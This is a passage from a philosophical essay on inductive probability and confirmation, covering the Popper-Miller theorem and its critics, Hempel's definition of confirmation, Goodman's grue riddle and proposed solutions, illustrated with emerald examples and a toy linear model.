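Scientists also make claims about all emeralds, and in an infinite domain Carnap's rules give these claims a probability of zero. With λ = 2, the probability that the first N emeralds are all green is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Observations do not help. After n green emeralds, the probability that all N are green is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For example, someone who has seen 99 green emeralds gives the next one a probability of 100/101, but the probability that the next hundred are all green is only 1/2, and for the next 9,900 it is 1/100. For an infinite number it is zero. The same happens with any positive λ, because the factors approach 1 too slowly to keep the product away from zero.

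Carnap thought science did not need its laws to be probable. An engineer needs to know only how a particular bridge will behave, not how every bridge in the universe will. This seems right about engineers, but it would be strange if no amount of evidence could make it even slightly probable that all emeralds are green.

Popper drew a stronger conclusion. As *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains, he believed that every universal law has a prior probability of zero, and he argued from this against probabilistic induction in general, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. However, Carnap's rules don't show that every prior must give laws a probability of zero. For example, a prior can assign 1/10 to "all emeralds are green" and distribute the rest by the λ = 2 rule. After 99 green emeralds, the law then has a probability of about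 92 per cent. The evidence can raise the law's probability because the law started with a prior of 1/10, which did not come from the emeralds.

Popper had another objection, which does not depend on zeros. If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, then observing it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, 1/p(e), and the ratio between them stays as it was. In the toy model, f(x) = 2x and the cubic g(x) both give the labels 2, 4 and 6. Someone who thought f a thousand times more probable than g before seeing the labels will think it a thousand times more probable afterwards. Someone with the opposite preference will keep that too. Martin and colleagues quote Popper as calling this result "shattering". His own scientific example compares Newton's theory of gravitation with Einstein's on the evidence available in 1917, which he took to fit both equally. (The example is doubtful,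 because by then Einstein had already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.)

The result is less damaging than Popper thought. Evidence can change the ranking of hypotheses that make different predictions about it, as a fourth label would for f and g. When hypotheses make the same predictions about all the evidence, any preference between them has to come from something other than the evidence, for Popper as much as for Carnap. A believer in probabilistic induction can accept the result and say that priors supply this preference.

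### The Popper-Miller theorem

The objections so far concern where the prior comes from. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, argued that probabilistic induction is impossible whatever the prior. Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years.

They measure the support that e gives to h by how much it raises the probability of h:

s(h, e) = p(h | e) − p(h).

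Any hypothesis h is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not-e". Whether e is true or false, one of these disjunctions is automatically true, and the other is true exactly when h is.

"h or e" is the strongest consequence of h that the evidence e entails, because anything that follows both from h and from e also follows from "h or e". "h or not-e" is the weakest claim we can add to e to deduce h. It has no content in common with e, since only logical truths follow both from it and from e. Popper and Miller therefore regard "h or not-e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence.

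Its support is easy to work out. Once we have observed e, "h or not-e" is true exactly when h is, so its probability is p(h | e). Beforehand, it was false only if e was true and h false, so its probability was 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h | e)). Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives

s(h or not-e, e) = p(h | e) − 1 + p(e)(1 − p(h | e)) = −(1 − p(h | e))(1 − p(e)).

Neither factor can be negative. Both are positive unless e was certain beforehand or makes h certain, so outside those cases the support is negative. "h or e" has a probability of 1 once we observe e, so its support is 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. The two amounts of support add up to s(h, e).

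So the evidence e raises the probability of the half of h it entails and lowers the probability of the other half. If e supports h overall, it does so only because the first effect is larger. Popper and Miller concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive", and called the result "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability.

We can test this on two emeralds, where e is "the first is green" and h is "the second is green". Then "h or e" means that at least one is green, and "h or not-e" means that the second is green if the first is. Write G for green and N for not green. If we give each structure equal weight, GG and NN get 1/3 each, and GN and NG get 1/6 each. If we give each state equal weight, all four get 1/4.

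| | Equal structures | Equal states |
|---|---|---|
| p(h) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p(h given e) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Support for "h or e" | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Support for "h or not-e" | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| Total support for h | 1/6 | 0 |

The theorem holds in both columns, but only the first learner's expectations change. It also holds for a learner whose expectations change in the wrong direction, such as Neth's example of someone who draws both stones from an urn and is two-thirds confident that it contains one of each colour. For this person, a green first stone makes a green second stone *less* probable. The two halves receive 1/6 and −1/3, for a total of −1/6. The theorem therefore cannot be used to tell whether someone learns from experience.

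The theorem does bear on the missing premises of the previous section. The weakest premise that would complete an argument from e to h was "if e, then h", which in standard logic is equivalent to "h or not-e". The theorem shows that observing e never makes this premise more probable. When structures are equally probable, its probability falls from 5/6 to 2/3. It falls because the premise was true by default in every case where the first emerald was not green, and the observation eliminates those cases. Still, the result confirms that the first emerald does not supply the link between itself and the next one. The learner gave that link a probability of 5/6 in advance, and the 2/3 that remains is her final confidence in the prediction.

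### Whether the support is deductive

Most replies accept the algebra but reject the interpretation. Donald Gillies defended the argument in 1986 in a simple form, which Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* quotes. He reasoned that because "h or e" follows logically from e, the support it receives must be purely deductive. Any inductive support must therefore be in the other half, where the support is always negative.

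Ellery Eells answered in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988) that when evidence entails a statement, its support for that statement need not be deductive. The paper gives two numerical cases. In both, the evidence e gives "h or not-e" a support of −0.2. But it gives "h or e" a support of 0.3 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so e supports the hypothesis h overall in the first (0.1) and counts against it in the second (−0.1). The difference comes entirely from the support for "h or e", which was supposed to be deductive, even though the deductive relations are the same in both cases.

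Eells thinks deductive support is all or nothing, because evidence either guarantees a conclusion or doesn't. Entailment explains why "h or e" ends up with a probability of 1, but not how far the probability rose, which depends on the prior. In the emerald example, "the first is green" entails "at least one is green" in both columns of the table, but the support is 1/3 in one and 1/4 in the other, because the learners gave different weights to the possibility that neither is green. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* (1996) argues more generally that probabilistic support can vary greatly while all the deductive relations stay fixed.

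This objection seems decisive against Gillies's version. If all support were deductive, two learners who accept the same evidence and make the same valid deductions would have to give the prediction the same support. But a learner who weights structures equally gives it support of 1/6, while one who weights states equally gives it none.

Burke Townsend criticised the "deductive part" on different grounds in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989). According to Intellectual Mathematics, he noted that on Gillies's reading nearly any evidence gives deductive support to any hypothesis, even one it refutes. For example, "the first emerald is green" refutes "neither emerald is green". If the structures are equally probable, the disjunction of these two statements has a prior probability of 5/6, so the refuted hypothesis would still receive deductive support of 1/6.

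I. J. Good also found it suspicious that some "part" of every hypothesis follows from the evidence, whatever the hypothesis is about. Intellectual Mathematics considers this objection weaker. If we discover that space violates Euclid's parallel postulate but satisfies his other axioms, we have refuted Euclidean geometry. But the theorems that do not need the postulate survive, so it is reasonable to say that the evidence supports part of the theory it refutes.

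### Whether the other half goes beyond the evidence

Popper and Miller did not need Gillies's step. In a longer 1987 paper, they relied on the claim that "h or not-e" is all of h that goes beyond e. Richard Jeffrey had contested this claim in 1984, and ten years later Colin Howson and Allan Franklin, quoted in Intellectual Mathematics, remarked that nearly everyone had rejected it.

Most consequences of h follow from neither e nor "h or not-e" alone, but only from the two together. The clearest example is h itself, the prediction that the second emerald is green. It goes beyond e, the observation that the first one is green, but it doesn't follow from "the second is green if the first is", which would also be true if neither were green. So the part of h that Popper and Miller take to contain everything h adds to e doesn't contain the prediction itself.

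Popper and Miller admitted the facts but denied that these mattered, because nobody had produced a case of positive support without some deductive connection between the hypothesis h and the evidence e. They count h and e as deductively unconnected only if the two have no consequences in common except logical truths. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that h must then be true whenever e is false. But if the falsity of e would guarantee h, learning that e is true can never make h more probable. Positive support therefore cannot meet Popper and Miller's standard for purely inductive support.

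Ordinary predictions fail the requirement that they share no non-trivial consequences with the evidence. "The first emerald is green" and "the second emerald is green" both entail that at least one emerald is green, so by this standard the most familiar kind of induction is already partly deductive. It is hard to see why sharing this weak consequence should make predicting one emerald's colour from another's a deduction.

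Isaac Levi tried to improve the argument instead of refuting it. He thought that if two hypotheses are equivalent given the evidence, the evidence should give them the same inductive support. Since h and "h or not-e" are equivalent given e, the inductive support for h would then be negative, as it is for "h or not-e". Intellectual Mathematics replies with a case in which the evidence refutes both hypotheses. Given that the first emerald is green, "neither is green" and "the first is not green" are equivalent, because both are false. If structures are equally probable, the observation lowers the probabilities of these hypotheses by 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. If the inductive part is the same for both, the difference of 1/6 must be deductive support for "neither is green" from an observation that refutes it. Townsend found the same absurdity in Gillies's version.

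Popper and Miller challenged their critics to find a better description of the excess content of h. Alberto Mura responded with *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive* (1989), which develops Jeffrey's remarks into a measure of the inductive component of an inference. On his measure, typical predictions from repeated instances or analogy are purely inductive. Andrew Elby offered another account in 1994. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman instead swapped "and" and "or" in the original argument, dividing h into the cases "h and e" and "h and not-e", and reached the opposite conclusion. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction* rejects their version because the two cases are not parts of h. For example, "both emeralds are green" is a stronger claim than "the second is green", so it cannot be part of the weaker claim's content.

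Searching for the right division may be a mistake, because evidence can make a claim more probable while making one of its consequences less probable. Michael Redhead noted this in *On the impossibility of inductive probability* (1985), and *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) develops the point. Suppose a stone is equally likely to come from Colombia, Brazil or Zambia, and a test then rules out Brazil. The probability that it is Colombian rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the probability that it is South American falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Every Colombian stone is South American, but the test has ruled out the only other South American country the stone could have come from.

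Evidence e can raise the probability of h while lowering the probability of "h or not-e", which is a consequence of h. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* points out that if the support for h is the sum of a deductive share and a positive inductive share, the deductive share must be smaller than the total. Anyone who insists that the part of h entailed by the evidence must gain at least as much as h itself has therefore ruled out positive inductive support before considering any example. On this view, Popper and Miller's demand for a better division begs the question.

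(A more recent paper with a similar title, Eyre's *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (2023), concerns a separate puzzle about whether one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Eyre himself warns readers not to confuse the two.)

### Support without a prior

Martin and colleagues take the theorem more seriously than most of its critics do, and propose replacing the ordinary probability of a hypothesis with two numbers, an upper one for how far the evidence leaves the hypothesis possible and a lower one for how far the evidence supports it. Before there are any data, every hypothesis that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction has an upper number of 1 and a lower number of 0. They then reduce the upper number for hypotheses that would make the observed result surprising, using a calculation like that in a significance test. The lower number for a hypothesis is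 1 minus the upper number for its negation, so it rises only when the evidence counts against every alternative.

After ten successes in ten trials, for example, the hypothesis that the chance of success lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has an upper number of about 0.42. Its lower number is still 0, because a chance above 0.9 explains the result at least as well. The method also gives a single estimate for the next trial. After two successes in two trials, this estimate is 0.75, the same as Laplace's. For longer runs of successes, the estimates generally fall between those of Laplace and Jeffreys.

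On this approach, the lower number for "h or not-e" can rise. Once we have observed e, the claim amounts to h, so it has the same lower number as h. No earlier probability included all the cases where e is false, so observing e does not remove any. The theorem does not apply because it is about changes in a single probability distribution over hypotheses and evidence together.

This calculation doesn't require a choice of λ, but it does assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this. They hold that evidence means nothing without a model to give it a context, and they set aside the question of how to check the model against reality. For the emeralds, the model has to include the next stone. If the gemmologist allows that a stone from a new seam may have a different chance of being green, she can infer nothing about it from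 ten green stones from the old seam.

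## Goodman's new riddle: why logical form is not enough

Carnap looked for a number that measures how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Carl Hempel thought the simpler question of whether the evidence supports the hypothesis at all came first. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) sought to answer it with purely formal criteria, like those logicians use to check a deduction. Such syntactic criteria depend only on the logical form of sentences, not on what their predicates mean. They were meant to determine whether given evidence confirms a given hypothesis, not to generate hypotheses, which Hempel thought no set of rules could do.

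### Confirmation by instances

The simplest criterion of confirmation comes from the philosopher Jean Nicod. A green emerald confirms "all emeralds are green", an emerald of another colour counts against it, and anything that is not an emerald is irrelevant. Hempel objected that this makes confirmation depend on wording. "All emeralds are green" is logically equivalent to "whatever is not green is not an emerald", but a green emerald is an instance of only the first. He therefore required that whatever confirms a sentence also confirm every logically equivalent sentence.

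Under this requirement, a red pencil confirms "all emeralds are green". The pencil is neither green nor an emerald, so it confirms "whatever is not green is not an emerald", which is logically equivalent. Philosophers call this result the raven paradox because Hempel's example was about black ravens. Hempel kept the requirement and attributed the apparent paradox to misunderstanding. Anyone who defines confirmation by form alone must accept some consequences like this, because form does not distinguish natural-sounding predicates like "emerald" from clumsy ones like "not green".

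Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, gave a definition that covers hypotheses of any form. The *development* of a hypothesis for some objects is the hypothesis restricted to those objects, as if nothing else existed. An observation report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails the development of that hypothesis for the objects the report mentions. The report confirms whatever follows from the sentences it directly confirms.

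Suppose the report is that stone 1 is an emerald and is green. The development of "all emeralds are green" for stone 1 is "if stone 1 is an emerald, it is green". The report entails this, so it confirms the law. The law entails that if stone 2 is an emerald, it is green, so the report confirms that as well, although nobody has examined stone 2. Each of these calculations is a deduction. The inductive step is in the definition of confirmation, which lets a law that holds of the examined stones count as confirmed for all stones.

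Hempel credited the basic idea of this definition to Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who later produced the best-known objection to it.

### Grue

Goodman set out the objection fully in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us evidence that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a certain room is a third son gives us no evidence that the other men in the room are. The two generalisations have the same form, yet only the one about copper gains support from its instances. Goodman's next example makes it much harder to apply the obvious remedy, which is to rule out the generalisation about the room by letting instances confirm only generalisations that mention no particular place or time.

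Let *t* be a fixed time. An object is *grue* if and only if it is either

- examined before *t* and green, or
- not examined before *t* and blue.

An object is *bleen* if and only if it is either examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. Suppose *t* is midnight tonight, the gemmologist has examined a hundred emeralds by this evening, and she will examine the next one tomorrow.

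| Examined before *t*? | Colour | Grue or bleen? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen |
| No | Green | Bleen |
| No | Blue | Grue |

An emerald can be grue without ever changing colour, though people often think grue emeralds turn from green to blue at midnight. A green stone that she examined this afternoon is grue, and tomorrow it will still be both green and grue, because she will still have examined it before *t*. If all emeralds are grue, those examined before midnight are green and the rest are blue, and may have been blue since they formed. The fact that emeralds keep their colour therefore does not rule out the hypothesis.

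The argument against syntactic rules then runs as follows.

1. The gemmologist has examined a hundred emeralds, all before *t*, and all were green.
2. By the definition, all hundred were also grue.
3. Suppose a syntactic rule permits the inference from "all hundred emeralds were green" to "the next emerald will be green".
4. The rule looks only at form, so it also permits the inference from "all hundred emeralds were grue" to "the next emerald will be grue".
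5. She will not examine the next emerald until after *t*. If it is grue, it is therefore blue.
6. So the rule supports two predictions, from the same observations, that cannot both be true.
7. Only the prediction of green is a good induction. The rule therefore fails to separate good inductions from bad ones.

"Stone 1 is grue" and "stone 1 is green" are different pieces of evidence if we leave out when the stone was examined. Hooker, in *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, notes that the statement that an emerald is grue, on its own, does not confirm that all emeralds are green, since the stone might be an unexamined blue one. But the gemmologist also knows when she examined it. "Stone 1 is an emerald, examined before *t* and green" is logically equivalent to "stone 1 is an emerald, examined before *t* and grue", so by Hempel's own requirement the two reports confirm the same hypotheses.

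The argument also works with properties other than blue. Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to things examined up to *t* that are green and to other things that are round. The hundred emeralds were all grund, so by the same rule the next one will be round. If we replace roundness with any other property, the same hundred emeralds support the prediction that the next one has that property. The subject of the sentence can be redefined in the same way. If an "emerose" is an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later, every emerose so far has been green, so by the same rule we should expect roses examined later to be green.

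Hempel had taken care to avoid a result like this. He rejected the principle that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger one because, together with his other conditions, it would let the report that something is a raven confirm Hooke's law about springs. Predicates like "grue" cause much of the same problem even without that principle.

### Whether Hempel's definition contradicts itself

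Hempel required that a consistent report never confirm hypotheses that contradict each other, and his definition provably meets this condition. He knew the condition might seem too strict, since a finite set of measurements can fit several mathematical functions that disagree elsewhere. Hooker argues that grue is almost certainly not a counterexample to the proof, although it looks like one, and that nobody had derived a formal contradiction from it.

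"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict only if some emerald is not examined before *t*. Under Hempel's definition, the report that stone 1 is an emerald, is examined before *t* and is green confirms both laws. It also confirms that *everything* is examined before *t*, because the development of that hypothesis for stone 1 is that stone 1 is examined before *t*. It is bizarre that a report about one emerald confirms this, but it keeps the confirmed hypotheses consistent with one another.

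We can try to expose the conflict by adding to the report that stone 2 is an emerald not examined before *t*. The development of each law then includes a claim about the colour of stone 2. The report entails neither claim, so it no longer confirms either law, or any colour for stone 2. Anyone would want Hempel's definition to favour the green law over the grue law, but it supports both when the report leaves out stone 2 and neither when the report includes it.

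Hooker concludes that grue creates no formal difficulty for Hempel but a serious informal one for every theory of confirmation. Hempel himself later gave up his original aim, accepting that confirmation "cannot be adequately defined by syntactical means alone". In the same comment, which Hooker quotes, he called ravens "blite" if they are black and examined before *t*, or white and not examined before *t*. He accepted that no number of black ravens examined before *t* would support "all ravens are blite".

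### The symmetry between green and grue

Step 4 of the argument has a weak point in treating "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" as sentences of the same form, because "grue" is short for something longer. In Hempel's formal language, one replaces defined words with their definitions before asking about confirmation. The grue hypothesis then becomes "every emerald is either examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue". A syntactic rule can detect this extra structure and might block projection of the hypothesis.

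Goodman replied that the extra structure belongs to the language one starts from. Suppose some people grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They can define ours:

- An object is green if and only if it is either examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen.
- An object is blue if and only if it is either examined before *t* and bleen, or not examined before *t* and grue.

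The table above confirms both definitions. For these people "grue" is a single word, and "green" is the artificial compound that mentions a time. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, presents this as a dilemma for a ban on predicates that refer to times. If the ban covers only predicates that contain such a reference, it misses the single word "grue". If it covers every predicate that one *can* analyse into terms that refer to a time, it covers all predicates, including "green".

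The symmetry also extends the argument from a rule that projects whatever has held of all examined cases to any syntactic rule, however complicated. Suppose two gemmologists use the same rule, but one speaks English and the other speaks a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen". Each has a hundred reports of emeralds examined before *t*, all described as "green" in English and as "grue" in the other language. The two sets of reports have the same structure, so if the rule leads the English speaker to expect a green stone, it must lead the other to expect a grue one, which will be blue. For example, Carnap's rule with λ = 2 gives green a probability of 101/102 in English, and gives blue the same probability in the other language.

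This symmetry is only between definitions, so green and grue may still differ in other ways. Greenness may be a more natural property, or people may be able to recognise it more directly. But a rule that uses such a difference relies on what the predicates mean or on facts about the world, not only on form.

### How the riddle differs from Hume's problem

Hume asked what justifies extending past regularities to new cases. Goodman's question would remain even if someone answered Hume. Suppose we knew that unobserved emeralds resemble observed ones. The observed emeralds resemble one another in being green and also in being grue. Tomorrow's emerald would continue the first resemblance if it were green and the second if it were blue, so the principle holds either way. Speaks suggests that assuming nature is uniform seems only to make the problem worse. The strong version of that assumption,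 that every observed regularity continues, was already false of swans, and for emeralds it leads to contradictory predictions.

Hume's explanation of *how* people form expectations has a similar gap. He thought that repetition produces a habit, but each emerald the gemmologist picked up was a repetition of both greenness and grueness, and she formed a habit about only one of them.

Popper's preference for the best tested hypothesis does not settle the question either. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make the same predictions about emeralds examined before *t*, so they have passed the same tests.

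Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, finds the riddle more disturbing than Hume's problem. We may have to accept that we cannot justify our expectations about the future, but here we cannot even explain which assumptions we are already making. He holds that an answer has to be a general rule that accounts for which generalisations scientists accept. A list of those generalisations would not be enough, since it would be useless for judging a new one. The answer need not show that our predictions will succeed, because that would return to Hume's question.

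### Rules and accepted inferences

This division of labour rests on Goodman's view of justification. He started with deduction. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions we accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought "this circle is a virtuous one" (quoted in Speaks).

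Logic has changed in this way. Traditional logic allowed the step from "all mermaids are green" to "some mermaids are green". Modern logic treats "all mermaids are green" as true because there are no mermaids, so it no longer allows the step. Logicians gave it up to get simpler rules, although it still sounds right to many people.

Goodman thought that predictions are justified if they follow valid rules of induction, and that the rules are valid if they accurately describe the inductions we accept. On this view, induction needs no further justification of the kind Hume demanded, and the remaining task is to find the rules. Grue is a counterexample to one proposed rule because that rule permits the inference that the next emerald will be blue. Nobody accepts that inference, so the rule misdescribes our practice. The counterexample doesn't require proof that the next emerald will be green.

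Hempel worked in much the same way. In *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, Hempel (1943) expected that some natural intuitions about confirmation would conflict, and that one would have to give up some of them for others of greater systematic importance. He kept the rule in the raven case and gave up the intuition that red pencils are irrelevant, but with grue he gave up the claim that formal rules are enough. It is reasonable to treat the cases differently, because letting a red pencil confirm a law about emeralds is odd but does not by itself support two incompatible predictions about the same stone.

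An obvious worry about Goodman's account is that a community that projected "grue" could bring its rules and inferences into agreement too. Mutual adjustment would then justify its prediction that the next emerald will be blue as well as our prediction that it will be green. Until *t*, its predictions would have been as successful as ours. Goodman can answer that anyone who wants a guarantee that the green prediction will come true is asking Hume's question again.

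But induction is less like deduction than Goodman needs it to be. A valid deduction from true premises never has a false conclusion, even in a community that rejects it. (Proving that the rules of logic have this property requires deduction, so a sceptic about deduction could still object.) Inductive rules have no such property, so a community's accepted practice cannot be tracking it. Goodman's account may correctly describe how people improve inductive rules without giving them any reason to think the improved rules are more reliable.

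### How far the argument reaches

Goodman's argument refutes any account on which the form of the sentences determines, in every language, which predictions the evidence supports. Deduction does depend on form in this way, since a formally valid argument stays valid when we replace "green" with "grue" throughout. The same replacement turns the gemmologist's good induction into a bad one, so its form cannot be what made it good.

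An account of induction can still be formal in a weaker sense. We can first choose a list of basic predicates that includes "green" and "blue" but not "grue" and "bleen", then mechanically apply a rule that gives a higher rank to shorter hypotheses written in those predicates. This rule ranks the green hypothesis above the grue hypothesis. Goodman's argument does not refute such a rule, but logical form does not determine which predicates belong on the list.

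Hempel already had a restriction of this sort, since he assumed that the predicates of his language stand for properties that observers can detect by the methods of the inquiry. This is a condition on meaning, although he hoped the rest of the theory would be syntactic. It is also too weak to exclude "grue", because a gemmologist with good light and a clock can tell whether the stone in her hand is grue.

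Preferring short hypotheses is not enough either, unless the vocabulary is fixed. Scorzato points out that one can define a new symbol, Ξ, that combines all the quantities in a theory so that the whole theory becomes the single equation Ξ = 0. Every theory that fits the data then has an equally short formulation in some language. His remedy is to take account of what scientists can measure directly, which again goes beyond logical form.

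The riddle does not refute probability theory, because the theory leaves open the choice between the green and grue hypotheses. The two hypotheses agree about every emerald examined before *t*, so observing a hundred green ones before then cannot change which is more probable. The rules of probability allow the gemmologist to start with either a very low prior for grue or a high one.

The same ambiguity affects the toy model f(x) = wx, whose training file pairs the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the labels 2, 4 and 6. Suppose these labels record some quantity y. Now define another quantity,

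z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

At the three recorded inputs the subtracted product is zero, so z equals y, and a file of z-values would be identical to the file of y-values. Training on either file sets w to 2, and the trained function returns 8 for the input 4. If the labels stand for y, the model predicts that y is 8. If they stand for z, it predicts that z is 8, so y is 8 + 6 = 14. The cubic g(x) looked contrived beside f(x) = 2x, but for someone who measures z, g is the straight line z = 2x and f is a cubic.

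## Answers to the riddle and what each adds to the data

Given Goodman's argument, something besides the form of the gemmologist's reports must explain why she should expect a green stone tomorrow and not a grue one. Philosophers call a predicate projectible if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases, so the task is to say what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not. Proposed answers draw on anything from the history of the language to the chemistry of gems.

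### Entrenchment

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman appealed to the history of how people have used predicates. He called a predicate *entrenched* to the extent that people have projected it, or projected other predicates that apply to exactly the same things. He held that when two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should drop the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. People have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue", so the gemmologist should drop the grue hypothesis.

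Goodman's rule depends on which predictions people have made, regardless of how many came true, so a community that had always projected "grue" should expect a blue stone. Goodman accepted that only habit makes the entrenched predicates the right ones. This fits his view that we justify rules by adjusting them to accepted practice, but it makes projectibility depend on people's habits rather than on anything about emeralds.

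Scorzato doubts that the rule correctly describes scientific practice. It is unclear when a hypothesis used today counts as the same one that people used in the past, or how to weigh a home experiment that someone can repeat thousands of times a day against a CERN physics experiment that took twenty years to prepare. Where the rule does give clear advice, he thinks the advice is bad, because it favours patching an old theory with ad hoc corrections over adopting a simple new one. Goodman allowed new predicates to inherit some entrenchment from related older ones. This explains how a new term can become projectible, but the patched theory would still have the better entrenched vocabulary.

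### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine proposed restricting induction to terms for natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect real similarities. "Green", unlike "grue", is such a term in our wider science. David Lewis made naturalness a matter of degree. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and the longer it takes to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. Neither green nor grue is perfectly natural, but grue is less natural because its definition has to include green, blue and the time of examination. Speakers of another language could define "green" in terms of "grue", but this wouldn't change which is more natural, because the definitions have to start from the most natural properties, and the world determines which those are.

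But the gemmologist has to know which properties are natural, and she cannot learn this from her hundred stones. Quine suggested that natural selection had fitted people's innate sense of similarity to the kinds that matter in nature. This may explain why "green" seems natural to us. However, creatures whose sense of similarity followed "grue" would have survived just as well until *t*, so our survival does not show that our sense of similarity will suit stones examined after *t*.

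One could instead count as natural the properties that our best scientific theories use. Scorzato objects that this defeats the purpose, because naturalness was supposed to help us choose those theories. It is very hard to say why the concept of a quark is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that our best theories use it. He adds that someone can state an absurd theory entirely in natural terms, as a crude general law with a long list of exceptions. A defender can reply that naturalness was only meant to exclude bad predicates, and that something else has to exclude bad theories. That seems fair, but it means natural kinds are at most part of the answer.

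### What would have been true of the stones anyway

In 1975, Frank Jackson proposed a condition about the observed stones. As Thorn and Schurz (2024) explain in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, the basic idea is that a property is projectible from a sample only if each thing in the sample that has it would still have had it outside the sample.

Stone 12 is green, and the gemmologist examined it this afternoon. If she had left it in the ground, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because a green stone that nobody examines before *t* is bleen. The same is true of the other ninety-nine stones. So "green" passes the test and "grue" fails it, although the gemmologist's reports support both descriptions equally.

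Thorn and Schurz think some such condition is necessary but show that it is not sufficient. Suppose the gemmologist describes each of her hundred stones so precisely that no other emerald fits any of the descriptions. She then defines a predicate that applies to anything that either fits one of these descriptions or is blue. All hundred stones satisfy this predicate, and they would have satisfied it even if she had not examined them, since each would have had the same shape and weight. If she projects the predicate, she will expect every other emerald to be blue.

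Freitag made another proposal in 2016, that the problem lies in how the observer acquired her evidence. She knows that the stones are grue only because she knows that she examined them before *t*, and she examined no stones outside her sample before then. Thorn and Schurz reply with the case of Tamara, who sees the world through a sensor that shows only whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date when she examines her emeralds. When she learns it, she works out that they were all green. Here her belief that the emeralds were *green* depends on the date, yet she should surely still expect green stones and not grue ones.

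Their own answer starts from conditions under which induction works well. The first is random sampling, which gives every group of a hundred stones the same chance of being the sample. The second is that sampling doesn't change the intrinsic properties of things, meaning those that depend only on the thing itself and its parts. They simulated samples of 100 from a population of 10,000, with a million trials for each frequency of a property such as green. Even in the worst case, when half the population had the property, its frequency in the sample differed from that in the population by just under 0.04 on average.

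They also tested a grue-like predicate, which applies to things that are either green and in the sample or not green and outside it. If everything is green, the whole sample satisfies this predicate and nothing else does. Its frequency is then 1 in the sample and 0.01 in the population, so someone who projects it will be wrong by 0.99. The result differs from the one for green because the gemmologist's choice of sample affects which things satisfy the grue-like predicate but not which things are green.

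Random sampling also helps with the list of a hundred descriptions. If all the other stones in a population of 10,000 are green, only her hundred stones satisfy that predicate. If she had written the list before drawing the sample, she could have expected to draw about one of those hundred stones. The predicate fits her whole sample only because she wrote the list afterwards.

A speaker of the grue language might insist that grue is the intrinsic property. Thorn and Schurz answer that whether a property is intrinsic does not depend on language, so either this speaker or one who thinks green is intrinsic is factually wrong, and common sense and science support the second. They concede that science rests on induction, but they are not trying to answer Hume. A practical limit is that nobody can draw a random sample that includes stones that have not formed yet. Thorn and Schurz still give natural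 properties a role, arguing that they are more reliable guides when the sample is small.

### Prior probabilities

A Bayesian represents degrees of belief as probabilities, updates them on evidence, and distinguishes the two hypotheses by their prior probabilities. Suppose the gemmologist initially gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 1/10 and "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 1/10,000. The remaining probability goes to the hypothesis that each stone is equally likely to be green or not. A hundred green stones observed before *t* practically eliminate this third hypothesis. The probability of the green hypothesis rises to about 0.999 and that of the grue hypothesis to about 0.001.

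Both hypotheses have become roughly ten times more probable, so the evidence supports the grue hypothesis too. But the ratio of their probabilities is the same as when she started, as it was for the two functions in the toy model.

The prior is less arbitrary if she considers many possible values of *t*. Suppose she examines one stone a day and allows that they might turn out blue from any day onwards. This gives infinitely many hypotheses, whose probabilities together cannot exceed 1. For example, she could give the green hypothesis 1/10 as before, a change on the first day 0.9/2, a change on the second day 0.9/4, and so on. After ten green stones, the remaining change hypotheses have a total prior of 0.9/1,024, and the probability of the green hypothesis is about 99 per cent. If all the stones are green, any prior that gives the green hypothesis a positive probability will eventually make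 it highly probable, but this could take a very long time. Someone who initially gave nearly all the probability to a change on day 1,001 will expect a blue stone that day, after a thousand green ones.

Scorzato objects that priors still matter for any realistic amount of data, and that we can choose them only by some standard other than the evidence. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, adds that a Bayesian must show that a calculus devised for games of chance suits every kind of uncertainty. Bayesians can correctly reply that the calculus at least makes the assumption explicit, since anyone can see how much more probable they made green than grue. But the calculus doesn't determine how much more probable green should be.

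### Changing one's mind as little as possible

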